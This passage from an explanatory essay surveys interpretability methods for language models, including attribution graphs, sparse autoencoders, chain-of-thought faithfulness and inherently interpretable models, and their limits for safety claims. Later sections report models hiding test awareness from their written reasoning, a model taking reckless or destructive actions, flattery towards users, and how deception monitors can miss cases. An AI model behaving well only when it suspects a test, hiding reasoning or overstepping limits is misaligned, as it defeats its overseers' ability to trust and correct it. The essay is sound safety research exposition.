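4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two.
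5. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group similar features by hand, then suppress a group in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Each feature's input is a sum of contributions. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The sum is exact only for this prompt, because the error terms and attention patterns differ between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to the linear approximation of a function near one point, which is also the idea behind LIME. Without the error terms, the best substitute built for a smaller model chose the same next token as that model on only half of the test prompts.

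The companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skips Texas. To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then wrote "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the step through Texas is real, because the researchers changed the original model and correctly predicted its new output.

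Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture just a small part of what the model does.

Many of the failures come from keeping attention fixed. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why attention went to that word. In simpler models, this happens because the word before it was also "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified that option.

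The graphs can also fail on the prompts that interest safety researchers. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with misspellings and erratic capitals, the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The substitute model was trained on ordinary text and probably reproduced the original poorly on such an unusual prompt.

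### Why circuits for all inputs are harder

The substitute model also has weights between features that are the same for every prompt. A map of these weights would come close to a global explanation. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read such a map but found most of the connections hard to understand.

One reason is interference. Millions of features write to and read from the same set of numbers, so almost any two have some weight between them. If no text ever activates both features, even a large weight between them has no effect on the model's behaviour. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no obvious relation to games.

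To filter out interference, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × average(a₁ × a₂) / average(a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the earlier and the later feature, and the averages run over many texts. The adjustment made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret, but it can hide suppression. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0 however important the connection is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and topics suppress features for declining to answer. A global map that leaves out suppression would miss part of the explanation for why the model makes things up.

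The adjusted weights are similar to an average over many attribution graphs, so, like other averaged local explanations, they lose the conditions under which each explanation holds. They also leave out connections through attention, which vary in strength with the prompt.

The approach worked much better on a narrow set of inputs. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5. This is a group explanation, like the separate rules for salaried and self-employed applicants in the toy loan model. Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can list every input, which nobody can do for requests that might lead a model to deceive someone.

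### Features that recur across inputs

Some post-hoc methods look for a part of the model that has the same meaning in every context. A developer who found a part that represents deception could check it in every conversation, without explaining each answer from scratch.

A probe, a small classifier, can test whether a model's activations contain particular information. Its main weakness is that a model can contain information without using it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites studies in which probes detected properties that the model did not use when making predictions, and others in which probes scored highly on randomised representations of text. An accurate probe for "this statement is false" would therefore not show that the model's answer depended on the statement being false.

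A probe can also detect only the concepts its designer chose, whereas a **sparse autoencoder** doesn't need a list of concepts. It learns a large dictionary of features and expresses the activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few of them. People then label the features by reading the texts that activate them. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety.

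These features have several known faults:

- **Instability.** According to the same paper, autoencoders that start training from different random numbers learn different features. On some standard tests, including one of editing the model's behaviour, random autoencoders did as well as trained ones.
- **Splitting.** A concept may be divided among many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They were using their own substitute model, which is closely related to a sparse autoencoder.
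- **Absorption.** A specific feature can take over cases from a general one, leaving something like "American cities except New York and Los Angeles".
- **Wrong labels.** In the addition study, the researchers first mistook a feature for "6 + 9" for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could check every sum.

Feature splitting is a particular problem for safety monitoring. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to lies about money but not to lies about test results, and its inactivity would then be falsely reassuring. Suppressing a feature and watching the output, as in the Dallas experiment, can show that the model uses the feature, but not that the feature covers every case its label suggests.

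### When the model explains itself

Many language models write out a **chain of thought**, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This explanation is in-situ, because each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the rest. The steps can therefore influence the answer, but ordinary training doesn't require the model to write down everything else that influences the answer. With the Dallas prompt, for example, the model got from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing any intermediate steps.

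Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a way to look for what the text omits. One model translates an activation into a description in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to commit blackmail, the descriptions included suspicions that the situation was a test, which Claude's text didn't mention. The method also found signs of suspicion in other tests, even where the text almost never mentioned them.

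RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The rate was below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. This low rate makes it less likely that the method finds such signs everywhere.

These figures measure how often one kind of internal content is missing from the text. They don't show how often the chain of thought omits what caused the answer, because a model might represent a programming problem as a test and still write the same program it would have written otherwise. The descriptions are themselves post-hoc explanations, and one may mislead a human reader even if a network can rebuild the activation from it.

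To find out whether the hidden content matters, researchers have to change it and see whether behaviour changes. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic ran such experiments on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company looked for signs of unspoken test awareness in the activations, then suppressed them and studied the effect on the model's behaviour.

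### Training language models to be readable

Developers can also try to avoid these problems by training a different kind of model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

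The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could still perform it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another indicates whether it is single or double, and attention copies that information to the end of the string.

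Understanding a circuit gave the researchers general knowledge that an explanation of one output rarely provides, and they used it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. The researchers confirmed that long lists cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

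Even so, the researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be interpreted on their own, far more than in ordinary models. But the models remain tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and consider such models too inefficient to ever match the most capable ones. They have also begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. The sparse model would then be a surrogate and, like any surrogate, might not work in the same way as the original.

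#### Concepts built into the output

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs released in August 2026, reports on a much larger system. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. An automated pipeline first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones of voice. During training, the model learned to predict these concepts and to express its internal state as a sum of three parts, so that the score for any next token is

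logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from the labels, and the model learns about three times as many unnamed ones without labels. Because the sum is exact, a user can see how much each concept added to a token's score. Steerling-8B also learned to fill in masked words, so researchers can remove a word from a prompt without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

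The paper's case against post-hoc methods rests on two conditions. An explanation should predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the intervention should be of a kind the model encountered in training. Probes can fail the first condition because they can detect information the model doesn't use, and changing that information has no effect. Methods that delete words can fail the second. A post-hoc explanation can still meet the first condition in a particular case, as in the Dallas experiment, although Claude had not encountered that kind of feature suppression in training.

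Steerling-8B's guarantee is limited too. The company reports that concepts account for about 88% of the size of the model's scores, but that includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts added 5 to a token's score, unnamed ones added 3 and the remainder added 2, the reported share would be 80%, although named concepts would supply only half the score. The layers that calculate the concepts are still a black box, as in other concept bottlenecks. The paper says that it doesn't claim people can understand the entire model.

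The built-in concepts also did not always work as intended. Near the end of the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state. About a third of the concepts failed to activate at any strength. The researchers attributed this to the absence of such changes during training, and added a training phase that improved steering.

It is harder to establish how much performance a model loses by being interpretable. Across seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, while six open models of similar size range from 48% to 67%. After training to follow instructions, it averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 28% to 55% for five comparable models. The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of interpretability.

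A fairer test compared small models with and without the concept module on the same data. The researchers describe the drop in performance from the module as small and constant over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module's share of the parameters also shrinks, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. But there is no version of Steerling-8B without the module to compare it with, so the claim that the drop stays small at full size is extrapolated from the smaller models.

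### Claims about every input

The claim "this model does not deceive its users" covers every conversation the model could have. One well-tested explanation of a deceptive answer is enough to refute it, but explanations of honest answers cannot prove it, however many there are.

Explanations of single outputs can at most support a statistical claim. If researchers examine 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 deceptive conversations in every million. The calculation assumes that the method would have recognised any deception, which is doubtful for attribution graphs, since they work for a quarter of prompts. It also assumes that the sample represents real use. If a model behaves differently when it represents a situation as a test, its behaviour in tests is weak evidence of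 its behaviour elsewhere.

However, a claim about the whole model doesn't necessarily require an explanation of the whole model. If researchers knew that deception always activates a certain set of features, they could monitor those features in every conversation and ignore the rest of the network. It is hard to establish that deception always activates them, because features can split into several others and people easily mislabel them.

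#### What developers use interpretability for

Anthropic used these methods in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, the report published with the model in February 2026, describes experiments that used attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles to investigate the model's behaviour. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Most of the assessment consisted of other tests, such as evaluations of sabotage and honesty.

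The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April, describes analyses of the model's internals, including large-scale monitoring of activations during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, lists some of the features involved, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". The researchers used gradients to identify features that affected the model's output. This evidence is modular, because it concerns parts of the model, but it covers many inputs. It comes closer to supporting a general claim than a collection of attribution graphs would. It still can't rule out deception that involves unlabelled features or occurs only in situations missing from the transcripts.

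In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Evidence from particular cases can support this finding well because the claim is only that this sometimes happens. Showing that a model never does this would require much more evidence.

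None of these uses provides a global explanation. The developer combines local and modular evidence about the model's internals with behavioural tests to judge the model as a whole. Other developers may work differently.

#### Has interpretability made models safer?

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but concedes that it had not come close to making AI safer. Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. To assess a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave.

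Some sceptics go further and argue that the best models will always be too complex to explain usefully. Potts replies that neural networks, unlike living things, were designed by people, who can inspect them completely. That access makes experiments like the Dallas one possible, but it doesn't make the results short enough to read. Potts has a stronger answer to the complaint that interpretability never improves models. For example, discovering the attention mechanism behind the "Aunt Sally" prediction led to better designs for another type of language model.

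The 2026 system cards somewhat weaken Potts's concession. Researchers found internal signs of test awareness in models that hardly mentioned it in writing, and reading the output alone would have missed these signs. Detecting test awareness doesn't fix it, but Potts argues for long-term investment in interpretability on the grounds that behavioural tests will eventually stop being enough. Test awareness could make them insufficient, because a model that behaved well only when it represented its situation as a test could pass every behavioural test and still be unsafe in use.
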